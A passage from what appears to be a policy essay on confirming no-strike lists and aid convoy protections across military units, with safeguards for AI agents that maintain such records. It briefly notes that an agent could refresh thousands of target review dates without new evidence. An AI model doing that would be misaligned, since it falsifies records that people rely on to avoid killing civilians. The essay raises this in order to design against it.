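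A target entry should block a strike once it is out of date, and each review should require new evidence. Kaine (2026), a US senator's letter to the Secretary of War, cites public reports that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after an analyst raised concerns. If reviewers look at the same image again and enter a new date, the target only appears to be current. An agent could do this to thousands of entries in an afternoon, so its software should accept a new review date only with a source more recent than the last review.

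### A rule for agents and what it costs

These cases lead to the rule that no movement or fire may rely on a measure until the receiving side has confirmed it. The rule works like the acceptance gate for strikes, with the shooter's system as the main source of evidence. Until the confirmation arrives, an agent that has added a clinic to the no-strike list should report "entry saved, not confirmed by the units that could fire".

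A reply of "message received" is not enough confirmation. Each unit's system should return the location, the times and the version it has loaded, and ordinary software should compare them with the request. If a unit doesn't answer, the agent should not write the confirmation for it.

Waiting for every unit to confirm could take a long time. If 12 units could fire into an area and each has a 95 percent chance of confirming on time, the chance that all 12 will is only 54 percent. A better default is to withdraw permission to fire into that area from any unit that has not confirmed. The convoy can then leave once software or a commander has verifiably blocked the unconfirmed units from firing there. Sending them another message would not be enough, since they may not be receiving messages.

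This moves some of the risk onto troops, because a blocked battery cannot help soldiers under attack near the road. A commander therefore needs the power to restore its permission to fire. That decision should include checking the target directly against the current list and warning the convoy if it is close.

The delay can endanger aid convoys. World Central Kitchen told Binskin that waiting for movement approvals was frustrating and sometimes pushed deliveries into darkness. On the night of the attack, the trucks had finished loading by about 20:30 and then had to wait for permission. The roof markings were useless in the dark, and the IDF says the charity's staff hired armed guards because the journey was so late.

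The same statement describes an MSF convoy that reached an Israeli checkpoint in November 2023. Final approval had come shortly before the convoy set out, and the soldiers at the checkpoint, who did not know about it, told the convoy to wait. Its members feared being caught by nightfall and turned back without permission. Other soldiers then fired warning shots at what they took for an unknown group of vehicles. Two people died, possibly from ricochets, according to the IDF.

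Most of the confirmation should therefore happen the day before, with a short check at departure. If that check takes ten minutes, checking 100 convoys would take about 17 hours in total and could find the 11 or so whose protection had failed somewhere along the chain. The plan also needs a latest safe departure time. If confirmation has not come by then, the convoy stays where it is, provided that place is safe, and leaves the next morning.

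Holding back aid also puts people at risk. World Central Kitchen resumed work four weeks after the attack without confirmation that the army had changed its procedures, because it judged that the risk of people starving outweighed the risk to its staff. An agent can tell an aid organisation which units have confirmed and which have not, but it should leave the decision to travel to the people who will be in the vehicles.

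Aircraft can often take off while the checks continue, because the checks only have to be finished before the aircraft fire. In Kunduz, the crew could have left 69 minutes early and loaded the list on the way if their communications had worked, and they would not have needed communications for this if the list had already been on board. Checking this way delays an urgent mission only by the time it takes to compare one set of coordinates, which is short even for troops under fire.

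Protecting aircraft from friendly air defences is harder, because a missile crew may have less than a minute to decide. If a battery has not confirmed a flight, the aircraft can wait outside its range, but it burns fuel and may arrive too late to help. Ordering the battery to hold fire avoids the wait but leaves the people it defends open to attack. Holding fire only in one corridor, within a narrow band of altitude and for a few minutes, reduces both problems, although a pilot who strays outside those limits loses the protection.
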